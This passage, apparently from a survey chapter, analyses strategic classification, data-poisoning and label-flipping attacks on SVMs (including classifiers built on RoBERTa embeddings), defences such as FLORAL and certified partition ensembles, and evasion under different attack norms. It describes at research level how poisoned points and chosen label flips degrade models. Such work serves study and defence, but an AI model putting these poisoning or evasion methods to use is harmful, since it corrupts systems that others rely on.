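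The second part of the method is training the network. Changing its weights changes the loss directly, and also indirectly because people move their data in response. A learner that ignores the indirect effect treats the moved data as fixed, as in a Nash equilibrium. Geary and colleagues estimate this effect by differentiating the conditions that the best move satisfies, which gives the full slope of the loss that a Stackelberg leader needs.

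They trained networks with two hidden layers, using the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. They set the costs so that about half of the people in each dataset could game an ordinary linear classifier. The table gives percent accuracy on six of the nine datasets after people move.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Moved data fixed, older response | Moved data fixed, new response | Full slope |
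|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 80.75 | 67.55 | 81.30 | 85.50 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.20 | 56.42 | 60.81 | 64.19 |
| Houses | 93.31 | 93.19 | 95.13 | 96.00 |
| Statlog | 71.00 | 68.00 | 69.50 | 71.00 |
| HR Analytics | 78.84 | 80.25 | 78.71 | 78.21 |
| Mobile c36 | 62.18 | 63.60 | 85.96 | 64.46 |

Geary and colleagues describe the full-slope method as consistently better, which overstates the results. It clearly led on the first three datasets. It also came first on the three that aren't in the table, but by less than the margin of error. It only tied with ordinary training on Statlog, came last on HR Analytics, and trailed by more than 21 points on Mobile c36. In the tests, people can also change every feature equally easily, including ones a real applicant couldn't alter.

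### The burden on honest applicants

Raising the approval threshold by 2 keeps out undeserving applicants who would have gamed the old one, but deserving applicants have to meet it too. An applicant exactly at the old threshold must now spend 2 to get an approval worth 2, and so gains nothing.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the *social burden* as the average cost that deserving people must pay for approval. They assume that the cost of a move increases with how much it raises a person's apparent chance of being deserving. Under this assumption, any classifier that is more accurate than the ordinary one after people move also imposes a larger burden. The Stackelberg solution is the most accurate and the most burdensome of all the thresholds worth considering.

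The burden can also fall unevenly. If two groups are otherwise alike but every change costs one of them twice as much, that group's burden is twice as large, and raising the threshold widens the gap. Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 real American credit scores, using assumed costs for raising them. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher threshold would burden them more even if raising a score cost both groups the same. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) adds that unequal costs lead the learner to make errors that preserve the better-off group's advantage.

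One reply is to accept less accuracy. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold between the ordinary one and the Stackelberg one, depending on what is at stake. A disaster relief agency, for example, has limited funds and can lose them to false claims, but the people it should help may find it very hard to change their features. Milli and colleagues also show that the Nash equilibria in their model include thresholds below the Stackelberg one, which gives a learner another reason to prefer the simultaneous game.

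Other replies change the training problem. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) limits the difference in burden between groups. It finds that approving both groups at equal rates isn't enough, because the refused members of one group may still be much further from the threshold. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) doesn't tell people which of several classifiers is in use, and assumes they move only if doing so guarantees approval under all of them. In its example, this separates the classes with little burden, but the method doesn't suit people who would risk an easier move. Geary and colleagues write that nobody has yet found an adequate solution.

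Sometimes the learner can avoid burdening deserving applicants. Suppose the deserving applicants are all at 1.5 on a line and the undeserving ones are at −1.5. The shifted SVM puts the bar at 2, so every deserving applicant has to move by 0.5. A bar at 1.4 is just as accurate on these applicants, and nobody moves, because the deserving ones already pass and the undeserving ones are 2.9 away, which is too far to move. However, the strategic margin falls from 1.5 to 0.9, which leaves less room for error on new applicants.

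Shen and colleagues seek classifiers that discourage manipulation in this way when applicants arrive one at a time. Their main algorithm estimates each applicant's original features from the response and the true label, then retrains a widest-margin classifier. They prove that under certain conditions, including separable classes, both the mistakes and the manipulations eventually stop. On data from a lending platform and on artificial data, the algorithm generally produced fewer of both than earlier methods. But if the gap between the classes is narrower than 2, any classifier strict enough to reject every undeserving applicant also forces some deserving ones to change their features.

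## Attacks on the training data

Loan applicants and spam senders respond to a classifier that the learner has already trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker moves first by altering the training data, and the learner then trains on the altered data, so the attacker is the leader and the learner is the follower.

### When the attacker moves first

Many learners give outsiders a way into their training data. Some spam filters learn from their users' reports, for example, so an attacker with an ordinary account can mislabel messages, as Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, point out. The attacker then faces a bi-level problem:

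maximise the loss of w on clean data over all permitted changes to the training data

subject to w being the classifier that the learner obtains from the changed data.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) and *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) both describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game with the attacker as leader.

In poisoning, the learner faces more than an ordinary training problem, so Brückner and Scheffer's reason for setting such games aside doesn't hold. The learner needs a classifier that works on clean data, but it has to train on altered data without knowing which examples the attacker changed. If it solves the ordinary training problem, it learns from the false examples too.

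When the learner trains an SVM, its problem as the follower is convex and easy to solve, but the attacker's problem is hard because each change to the data leads to a different classifier. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe choosing which labels to flip as NP-hard, so attackers have to use approximate methods.

### Poisoned inputs

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) studies an attacker who adds a training example with a false label and chooses its features. The attacker uses the conditions for an optimal SVM to predict how the solution changes when the added example moves slightly, then moves the example in small steps that increase the SVM's hinge loss on separate data. The loss isn't convex in the example's position, so this search finds only a local maximum.

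The attack was tested on linear SVMs trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the reported runs, adding a single image to the training data raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. This image began as an ordinary digit with the wrong label, and it did much less damage before the attack modified it. In one run, the modifications gradually made a 7 labelled as a 1 look more like a 1.

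With only 100 training images, one example has an unusually large influence. The attacker in these tests also knows the training data and controls the label of the added example. Biggio and colleagues point out that a spam sender can send any message but can't decide how its recipients will label it.

### Flipped labels

An attacker who controls labels doesn't need to add training points. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert formulated label flipping as a bi-level optimization problem with a limit on the number of flips. Choosing 20 labels out of 300 allows more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and they stopped an exhaustive search after a month. Their approximate method looks for labels that the original classifier fits badly but a retrained one would fit well.

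The first tests of the attack used two artificial datasets with 100 training examples each. Using the attack to flip 20 labels raised the error rate of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel from 3.2% to 32.4% on one dataset and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error rate.

They then measured what percentage of labels an attacker must flip before an SVM does no better than guessing. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across ten real datasets, with 200 training examples from each.

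| Labels the attacker flips | Linear SVM | SVM with Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 37.0–47.0 | 6.6–41.8 |
| Examples nearest the boundary | 51.6–82.6 | 36.8–84.4 |
| Examples farthest from the boundary | 17.1–45.8 | 4.3–31.6 |
| Examples chosen by the 2012 method | 17.3–44.2 | 2.2–22.3 |

With the Gaussian kernel, the 2012 method needed the fewest flips on every dataset. With a linear SVM, it did about as well as flipping the farthest examples. Xiao and colleagues also attacked an SVM that corrects for random label errors, and found that it withstood random flips but not those chosen by the attacker.

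### Why support vectors matter most

Because w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, only examples with a non-zero dual weight αᵢ affect the boundary. The attack on inputs therefore stops making progress if the added example's weight falls to zero.

Flipping a label can turn an example with no weight into a support vector. Suppose a spam message has a score of 3, well outside the margin. If the attacker relabels it as legitimate, its hinge loss rises from 0 to 4. Unless the boundary moves a long way, the message stays on the wrong side, gets the largest possible weight, C, and pulls the boundary in the wrong direction.

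The cap C limits the damage because no single example can contribute more than C times its own length to w. In a linear SVM, distant examples can still have a large effect on w because they are long. Flipping the label of an example close to the boundary creates only a small violation, which a soft-margin SVM tolerates. This helps explain why flipping the nearest examples did the least damage in the 2012 tests, even though those examples tend to be the support vectors on clean data.

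### How FLORAL trains an SVM

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, ICLR 2025) presents FLORAL (Flipping Labels for Adversarial Learning), an SVM designed to resist label poisoning. The model is the leader in the Stackelberg game, and a simulated attacker responds by flipping the labels of the k examples with the largest dual weights.

Let uᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise, so that the new label is ỹᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2uᵢ). The model's problem is the ordinary dual with the new labels:

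minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ ỹᵢỹⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ over α

subject to Σᵢ αᵢỹᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C for every i,

where u maximises Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ over all choices of exactly k flips.

Here k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the kernel, and k alone is the number of flips. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Find the B examples with the largest dual weights. In the experiments, B is 2k.
2. Pick k of them at random and flip their original labels.
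3. Calculate the slope of the model's objective with these labels, and move α a small step down it.
4. Project α onto the permitted set, which means replacing it with the nearest α that satisfies the constraints.

The random choice in step 2 reduces the risk of getting stuck in a local optimum. The next round starts from the original labels, so the flips don't accumulate.

Suppose four messages lie on a line, with legitimate ones at −3 and −1 and spam at 1 and 3. An ordinary SVM gives the two inner messages a dual weight of 0.5 each and the outer ones 0. With k = 1 and B = 2, the attacker picks one of the inner messages, say the spam at 1, and relabels it as legitimate. The table shows one round with a linear kernel, C = 1 and a step size of 0.1.

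| Message at | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Label after the flip | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Dual weight before the round | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the step down the slope | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| After the projection | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

With the new labels, the contributions of the two inner messages cancel and w is zero. The slope is then −1 for every message, so each dual weight rises by 0.1. The constraint Σᵢ αᵢỹᵢ = 0 requires the two classes to have equal total weight, and only the message at 3 still has the spam label. The projection therefore raises its weight by 0.37 and lowers each of the others by the same amount, but not below zero. The message at 3 now has the largest weight, so the attacker may flip it in the next round.

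The projection always subtracts μỹᵢ from each weight and clips the result to [0, C], with μ chosen so that the constraint holds. For large datasets, Bal and colleagues find μ by repeated approximation instead of solving a quadratic program in every round.

### Three objections to a min-max version

A worst-case learner would instead minimise the largest total hinge loss that k flips can cause. Bal and colleagues give three reasons against this.

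The first reason given is that the hinge loss is only an upper bound on the error rate, so the labels that maximise it may not be the ones that cause the most mistakes. This is true, but FLORAL's attacker maximises the sum of the dual weights, which is also only a stand-in for the error rate and doesn't measure what happens after retraining.

Bal and colleagues also argue that the min-max attacker would choose the wrong examples. If the classifier is fixed and an example's label y times its score is m, where m is at least 1, flipping the label raises the hinge loss by 1 + m. The attacker therefore picks the examples farthest from the boundary on the correct side. Bal and colleagues say that such flips are easy to detect and that a soft-margin SVM resists outliers, so attacks on support vectors would do more damage. In the 2012 results, however, flipping the farthest examples did far more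 damage than flipping the nearest. Bal and colleagues also flip the labels of distant examples in their own Moon tests, described below, and the ordinary SVM loses a lot of accuracy.

The third reason is that the search for the best set of label flips would be enormous, even in a bi-level version where the attacker tries to shrink the margin. This objection applies to an attacker who anticipates retraining, but not to the min-max problem itself. There, the classifier is fixed while the attacker chooses, so it is enough to sort the examples by the increase in loss. FLORAL's attacker is also fast because it only has to sort the dual weights.

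### What the stability theorem guarantees

Bal and colleagues prove that FLORAL is locally stable around an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, the dual weights α̂ solve the SVM's dual problem for the labels ŷ, and ŷ comes from flipping the labels of the k examples with the largest weights in α̂. If training starts close enough to α̂ and the step size is small enough, the weights stay close and converge to α̂.

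Small changes in the weights don't alter which k examples have the largest weights, so near the equilibrium the attacker flips the same labels in every round. Training then only requires solving an ordinary convex SVM problem by projected gradient steps.

This argument requires a clear gap between the k-th and the (k + 1)-th largest weights. If more than k examples lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, they tie for the largest weight, C, and the argument fails. FLORAL is intended for noisy or poisoned data, which are likely to produce many of these ties.

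The proof also assumes that the attacker always flips the top k examples, but the algorithm picks k at random from the top B. With random flips, the labels keep changing even if the weights start at the equilibrium.

The proof also has a gap. It measures distance by the largest difference in any single weight, and this distance is supposed to shrink if the step size η is small. With a Gaussian kernel, the bound in the proof multiplies the distance by 1 − η + ηs in each round, where s is the largest sum of kernel values between one example and all the others. This factor is below 1 only if s is below 1, which is unlikely when hundreds of examples lie close together. The standard argument with Euclidean distance closes the gap if the training examples are all different.

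Another result gives conditions for convergence from any starting point. With a Gaussian kernel, its formulas require the number of training examples times η to exceed 4k. In the Moon tests, this product was at most 0.35 and 4k was at least 20, so the result doesn't apply to those tests.

Even where the theorem holds, it covers convergence but not accuracy. At the equilibrium, the dual weights are those an ordinary SVM would learn from the flipped labels. Experiments are needed to determine whether those labels lead to a better classifier than the original ones.

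### Tests against ordinary SVMs

The Moon dataset consists of artificial points in two interlocking crescents. Bal and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels on 500 training points and tested on points with correct labels. They flipped the points farthest from the boundary of a linear classifier trained on clean data, rather than choosing points by FLORAL's own rule. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The last column is for a neural network trained to resist small changes to its inputs.

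| Labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | FLORAL | Neural network | Network trained against input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.968 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
| 5% | 0.957 | 0.966 | 0.926 | 0.937 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.855 | 0.853 |
| 15% | 0.823 | 0.917 | 0.826 | 0.871 |
| 20% | 0.771 | 0.865 | 0.787 | 0.853 |
| 25% | 0.717 | 0.768 | 0.647 | 0.655 |

FLORAL lost almost nothing on clean data and gained about 5 points over the ordinary SVM when 25% of the labels were wrong. Its largest gains, more than 9 points, came at 15% and 20%. Training a network against input changes added almost 7 points at 20% but less than 1 point at 25%, so robustness to one kind of attack doesn't reliably carry over to the other.

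The comparison somewhat favours FLORAL, because Bal and colleagues tried several values of k for the main Moon results and reported the best. They found that small values work better on clean data and large ones on heavily poisoned data, so a learner who doesn't know how many labels are false has to guess k, much as a learner in the prediction game has to guess the transformation cost. Several of the competing defences, however, were given the true percentage of flipped labels as a setting.

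The second dataset, IMDB, contains film reviews labelled as positive or negative. RoBERTa, a language model, turned each review into a list of 768 numbers, and the SVMs trained on 20,000 of these lists. Bal and colleagues flipped the labels of the reviews that most influenced RoBERTa. On clean data, FLORAL and the ordinary SVM both scored 0.911. With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL scored 0.864 and the ordinary SVM 0.858.

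Bal and colleagues present FLORAL as a way to make models such as RoBERTa more robust. RoBERTa alone scored only 0.772 at 40%, and the ordinary SVM achieved about 94% of FLORAL's improvement over that score. Most of the benefit therefore came from putting an SVM on top of RoBERTa's output rather than from including an attacker in the SVM's training.

They also tested four other attacks. One used FLORAL's own rule to choose which labels to flip, on images of the digits 1 and 7. The other three, alfa, alfa-tilt and LFA, come from earlier papers, and alfa is a version of the 2012 method. The table gives final accuracy with 25% of the labels flipped. Its last column shows the best result from six other methods, including the two neural networks and defences that remove, relabel or reweight suspicious examples.

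| Attack and data | Ordinary SVM | FLORAL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORAL's own rule, digits | 0.741 | 0.830 | 0.822 |
| alfa, Moon | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.741 |
| alfa-tilt, Moon | 0.722 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| alfa-tilt, digits | 0.713 | 0.788 | 0.754 |
| LFA, Moon | 0.822 | 0.903 | 0.906 |

FLORAL beat the ordinary SVM in every row, and only one other method beat FLORAL in any row. FLORAL's advantage was less consistent when fewer labels were false. When LFA flipped 5% of the labels, the ordinary SVM scored 0.967 and FLORAL scored 0.954.

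Part of the improvement probably comes from undoing the real attack. An example with a false label tends to lie on the wrong side of the boundary, where its dual weight is C. The simulated attacker targets examples with large dual weights, so it often picks ones that the real attacker has already flipped, and a second flip restores the true label. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL recovered 25–35% of the poisoned labels on the Moon data.

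### Should the model be the leader?

FLORAL's attacker uses the model's dual weights to choose which labels to flip, but a real poisoner acts before those weights exist. Bal and colleagues respond that an attacker without access to the model could fit a similar SVM to the available data and use its weights instead, and that a defence shouldn't rely on secrecy. These are good reasons to assume a well-informed attacker, but they don't resolve the difference in timing.

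In a zero-sum game, putting the learner first is a safe simplification. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who adds false examples to clean ones. The learner removes outliers and then trains a linear SVM. For any loss that the attacker maximises and the learner minimises,

max over attacks of (min over w of the loss) ≤ min over w of (max over attacks of the loss).

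In a real attack, the attacker poisons the data first and the learner then trains on it. Moving second is never a disadvantage in such a game, so the learner's loss when it moves first is an upper limit on its loss in the real situation. Steinhardt and colleagues show that with a convex loss and a fixed rule for removing outliers, the two losses are close for large datasets.

They use this limit to estimate how much damage any attack could do. With a rule based on the true centre of each class, no attack they tried raised the error rate on the digits 1 and 7 above 4%, even with 30% false data added, and their estimated upper limit for any attack was 7%. When the learner had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the same amount raised the error rate to 40%. On film reviews, adding 3% false data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even with the true centres.

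This argument doesn't apply to FLORAL, because its game isn't zero-sum. Its leader's objective is also odd, because for fixed labels the minimum of the dual objective is minus the minimum of the primal, so labels that are harder to fit give a lower dual minimum. A true Stackelberg leader would account for how its weights affect the flips and would steer the attacker towards labels that are hard to fit, which a learner has no reason to do.

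The algorithm avoids this problem because it treats the flipped labels as fixed when it calculates the gradient. But then the model isn't acting as a Stackelberg leader. The equilibrium in the theorem is a Nash equilibrium, because the weights and the labels are best responses to each other. FLORAL is easier to understand as an SVM that trains on changing sets of false labels than as the solution of a game in which the model moves first.

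The learner can still lead, in a sense, by committing to a training method before the attack, even though it computes the weights afterwards. One such method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each label belongs to only one part, so flipping it can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 classifiers call a message spam, flipping 19 labels can't change the result, whatever the attacker knows.

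Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, improve this guarantee by calculating how many label flips each classifier can withstand. In one test on images, 10 classifiers had a stronger guarantee with these calculations than 1,000 had without them.

It is also possible to keep the attacker first and solve the problem exactly. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, ask whether any permitted set of flips would change an SVM's decision on a given example after retraining. The SVM's dual problem is convex, so they can replace it with its KKT conditions. These contain products such as z = αỹ, which aren't linear. But ỹ can only be 1 or −1, so the constraints

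−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − ỹ) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + ỹ) − α

give exactly the same z. If ỹ = 1 they force z = α, and if ỹ = −1 they force z = −α. After similar replacements elsewhere, the whole problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear costs and constraints but some variables that must be whole numbers.

This was the first such certificate for SVMs with kernels. It measures how robust an SVM is but doesn't make it more robust. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that it is practical only for a few hundred training examples. They also give a version that runs in polynomial time under certain conditions.

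FLORAL handles much larger datasets but offers no comparable guarantee. Bal and colleagues didn't test it against an attack that searches for the labels that would do the most damage after training with FLORAL. Mohgaonkar and colleagues list FLORAL among the defences tested only by experiment, and warn that such defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them, but they don't report an attack that breaks FLORAL.

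## How the weaknesses of robust and ordinary SVMs differ

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer compared seven spam filters, including an ordinary SVM and three versions of their Stackelberg game. They used four email collections: an email provider's mail (2007–2010), public mailing lists mixed with spam-trap mail (1999–2006), their own mail (2005–2010) and mail from the TREC 2007 competition. From the 4,000 oldest messages in each collection, they drew 20 training samples, each with 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. They tested the filters on 20 portions of later mail per collection, which gives 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. A filter wins a comparison if its F1 is significantly higher.

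| Filter | Wins and losses against the ordinary SVM | Against logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44–6 | – |
| Game with worst-case attacker | 50–8 | 29–0 |
| Game with linear attacker | 54–6 | 48–6 |
| SVM for invariances | 64–2 | 41–3 |
| Game with logistic attacker | 69–6 | 57–5 |
| Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 72–0 |

The Stackelberg filters used the logistic loss for the learner, so logistic regression, which has no attacker, is a fairer baseline for them than the SVM. Logistic regression beat the SVM 44 to 6. The game with a logistic attacker still beat logistic regression 57 to 5, but the worst-case game had 29 wins against it, compared with 50 against the SVM.

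The game with a logistic attacker did significantly better than the Nash filter in 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. Expecting senders to change mattered a great deal on this mail, but the assumed order of moves hardly mattered, which isn't surprising because the senders had never seen any of these filters. The study measures how well each filter copes with gradual change in the mail, not how well it withstands someone who has probed it.

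The counts also don't show how large the differences were. The 80 comparisons aren't independent either, because the same 20 trained filters were tested on every portion of a collection.

The advantage nearly vanished on the short TREC 2007 collection, where Brückner and Scheffer think the training and test messages came from almost the same distribution. On the provider's mail, the gap between the game-based filters and the two baselines also narrowed as the training sample grew from 50 to 3,200 messages, while the difference in computing time widened. Because more old mail gives a filter little information about how senders will change, part of the gain on small samples may have come from less overfitting, not from correctly predicting the senders' moves.

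### Two features and three kinds of attack

A robust SVM can also be easier to evade than an ordinary one. Suppose the training data are a spam message at (2, 1) and a legitimate message at (−2, −1), and the score has no constant b. The ordinary SVM chooses the shortest w with 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, which is (0.4, 0.2). An SVM that expects every feature to change by up to ε = 1 requires

2w₁ + w₂ − (|w₁| + |w₂|) ≥ 1.

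For nonnegative weights, this reduces to w₁ ≥ 1, so the solution is (1, 0). The attacker in this model can erase the second feature, so the robust SVM gives it zero weight.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, study an SVM that prepares for the opposite kind of attack, a large change to a few features. Their *infinity-norm SVM* solves

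minimise maxⱼ |wⱼ| + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) over w and b.

The penalty depends only on the largest weight, so the others can grow to the same size without increasing it. In the example, with a large C and no bias term b, the solution is (1/3, 1/3).

The table gives the size of the smallest change that moves the spam message to each machine's boundary. This size is the message's score divided by the dual norm of w.

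| | Every feature changes by up to this much (ℓ∞) | Euclidean distance | One feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM, w = (0.4, 0.2) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞-robust SVM, w = (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Infinity-norm SVM, w = (1/3, 1/3) | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

The ℓ∞-robust SVM is harder to evade than the ordinary one by changing both features a little, but easier to evade in the other two ways. Each machine is best in one column, and its result there is the highest possible without the bias term b. Without b, the boundary passes through the origin, so an attacker can always reach it by moving the message to the origin, which takes a change of 2, 2.24 or 3 in the three measures. The ordinary SVM isn't last in any column.

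### Preparing for the wrong kind of change

The infinity-norm SVM follows from Xu and colleagues' result that a norm penalty is equivalent to a worst-case attack with a shared budget. When this budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the matching penalty is the largest absolute weight. Demontis and colleagues argue that such a limit describes spam and malware attacks well, because the attacker wants to alter as few words or file components as possible.

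Experiments tested the idea on TREC 2007 email, represented by its 200 most informative words, and on PDF files, represented by counts of 114 keywords. Each training set had 500 items. The simulated attacker knew the classifier exactly, but for PDFs it could only add keywords. On both kinds of data, the infinity-norm SVM's performance fell more slowly than the ordinary SVM's as the attacker made more changes.

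They also altered an image of a handwritten 9 to pass for an 8. The infinity-norm SVM held up better against large changes to some pixels, and the ordinary SVM held up better against a slight blurring of the whole image. This agrees with the two-feature example, though it is only one image.

Recent work finds that the vulnerability of other classifiers also depends on the kind of attack. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) finds that robustly trained linear classifiers make more errors under Euclidean attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks, beyond what the difference in budget explains. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks defended models by how well they withstand attacks in several norms. A high rank in one norm doesn't imply a high rank in the others, and training against a given norm doesn't guarantee broad protection. The ranking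 can also change with the size of the attack, so comparing models at a single ε may lead to choosing the wrong one.

When the attacker's changes are limited in Euclidean norm, choosing between robust and ordinary SVM training hardly matters, because a learner who tunes C can find the same boundary either way. The risk of choosing the wrong norm arises when the robust SVM's boundary points in a different direction from the ordinary SVM's.

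### When a few features carry most of the weight

The size of the largest weight determines how few changes an attacker needs. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), by several of the same researchers, limits it directly. The learner solves the ordinary soft-margin problem with one more constraint,

lower limit ≤ wⱼ ≤ upper limit for every feature j.

The problem remains convex, and the learner can set different limits for features that are easier or harder to change.

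The tests used DREBIN, a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps, with 10,000 features that are each present or absent. In the ordinary SVM the largest weight was about 2.5, so two changes could lower an app's score by about 5. In the capped SVM the largest weight was about 0.5, so the same drop needed at least 10 changes. With false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, an attacker who knew the weights could reduce the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% with two changes, but needed 15 to do the same to the capped SVM. The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times, although these figures give 7.5 times. Without an attack, the capped SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary one.

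Demontis and colleagues measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weight by

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d · maxⱼ |wⱼ|),

where d is the number of features. E is 1 if all the weights are equal in size and 1/d if only one isn't zero. For the three machines in the two-feature example it is 0.75, 0.5 and 1, which is also their order of safety when the attacker changes one feature.

E can be misleading when the attacker can make only some kinds of changes. On the PDF data, Demontis and colleagues also trained an SVM whose penalty mixes the largest weight with the sum of the absolute weights. It had a lower E than the ordinary SVM but was harder to evade. The attacker could only add keywords, and adding a keyword lowers the score only if its weight is negative, whereas E counts all the weights.

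A filter with evenly spread weights is slower, needs more memory and is harder to interpret than one with many zero weights, because it uses almost every feature. The mixed penalty was a compromise, with many more zero weights than the infinity-norm SVM but slightly less security.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) combines three defences. It selects features that are hard to exploit, adds altered examples to the training data and picks a classifier at random for each decision. Evasion succeeded less often than against an ordinary SVM, and in most cases the attacker had to send more queries. Removing any of the three parts weakened the defence.

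### Kernel SVMs

An ordinary SVM isn't always easy to evade. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that used Gaussian and related kernels and were trained on several image collections with the hinge, squared and logistic losses. These classifiers were consistently harder to fool than neural networks with ordinary training. Their accuracy under attack was up to 40 percentage points higher with many classes and up to 70 points higher with two. For the median image in a collection of clothing pictures, a kernel classifier with logistic loss and no robust training withstood larger changes than a fully connected network trained on attacked images.

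Earlier work had found SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels easy to fool. Yadav and colleagues attribute their own result to the Laplacian kernel and to proper tuning of the Gaussian one. Tuning could matter partly because of the kernel's width, σ. With a Gaussian kernel, moving an input by a distance d changes the score by at most ‖w‖d/σ. If ‖w‖ = 2 and d = 1, this bound is 0.4 when σ = 5 and 4 when σ = 0.5.

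Tests of kernel classifiers can also make them look safer than they are. A narrow kernel makes the score almost flat far from the training data, so gradient-based attacks can fail there even if an evasive input exists nearby. Yadav and colleagues therefore also used attacks that don't use gradients.

They also trained kernel classifiers against attacks, using an approximation that keeps the two-class problem convex. On the clothing pictures, this robust version withstood larger changes than any other model they compared image by image. Here too, the benefit of robust training depends on the baseline, and is smaller when the ordinary classifier already has a suitable kernel.

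### Changes no real attacker could make

The number of altered features is only a rough measure of an attacker's effort, because some features are easy to change and others are essential to the attack. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (2019) reports that working malicious apps could evade both the capped and the ordinary SVM, although evading the capped one took more feature changes. In these tests, the capped SVM also detected fewer of the 5,952 unaltered malicious apps, catching 4,108 compared with the ordinary SVM's 5,330.

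Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested whether preparing for imaginary changes helps against real ones. They used four detectors of malicious PDF files, all SVMs with Gaussian kernels. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, classify a file by its internal structure. The other two, both versions of PDFRate, use the file's content and descriptive data such as the author's name.

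They modelled the contest as a Stackelberg game in which the learner moves first. Their simulated attacker starts from a malicious file's features x₀ and looks for the x that minimises

score(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖².

This is the linear attacker of the prediction game, except that features which record presence or absence stay at 0 or 1. Tong and colleagues trained in rounds:

1. Train an SVM.
2. Let the simulated attacker alter the features of malicious training files.
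3. Add the altered versions to the training data and retrain.
4. Stop when the attacker finds nothing new, or after a set number of rounds.

The learner keeps all earlier versions, as in the method of Teo and colleagues, so it can't forget an old attack while adapting to a new one.

To test the result, they ran EvadeML, a program that edits actual PDF files and checks that each one still behaves maliciously. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

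| Detector | Ordinary SVM | Trained on simulated feature changes | Same, with essential features fixed | Trained on EvadeML itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100 | 100 | 100 | No retraining needed |

Training on simulated changes helped the two structural detectors a lot but left them well short of what was possible, while for PDFRate it worked perfectly. Replacing PDFRate's numerical features with yes-or-no features worked just as well without any model of an attacker, which surprised Tong and colleagues. The choice of features can therefore matter as much as the choice between a robust and an ordinary SVM.

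The column with essential features fixed refers to what Tong and colleagues call *conserved features*, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. SL2013 has 8 among its 6,087 features, and Hidost has 7 among its 961. In this version of the training, the simulated attacker can't change them.

The two-feature example shows why this can help. The ℓ∞-robust SVM drops the second feature because the attacker can erase it in the model. If a real attacker can't change that feature, the classifier w = (0, 1) is impossible to evade, and the robust SVM has dropped the more useful feature. An attacker model that overstates the attacker's power over essential features can therefore make a classifier easier to evade.

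Ordinary feature selection doesn't find the conserved features. Tong and colleagues trained a linear SVM with a penalty that left eight features. Only three were conserved, and the classifier was easy to evade. A feature can be a good sign of malware just because attackers have been careless. Many malicious files have no named author, for example, but an attacker can easily add one.

The detectors trained on EvadeML did badly against other attacks, so the last column doesn't show that training on the real attack is always better when one is available. Most of them missed every file in the test against MalGAN, which adds features to a malicious file, while the detectors trained with conserved features caught them all. A program that edits real files tries only the edits built into it, whereas the simulated attacker tries any combination of features. Training against this wider range of attacks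 helps if the learner rules out the most unrealistic combinations.

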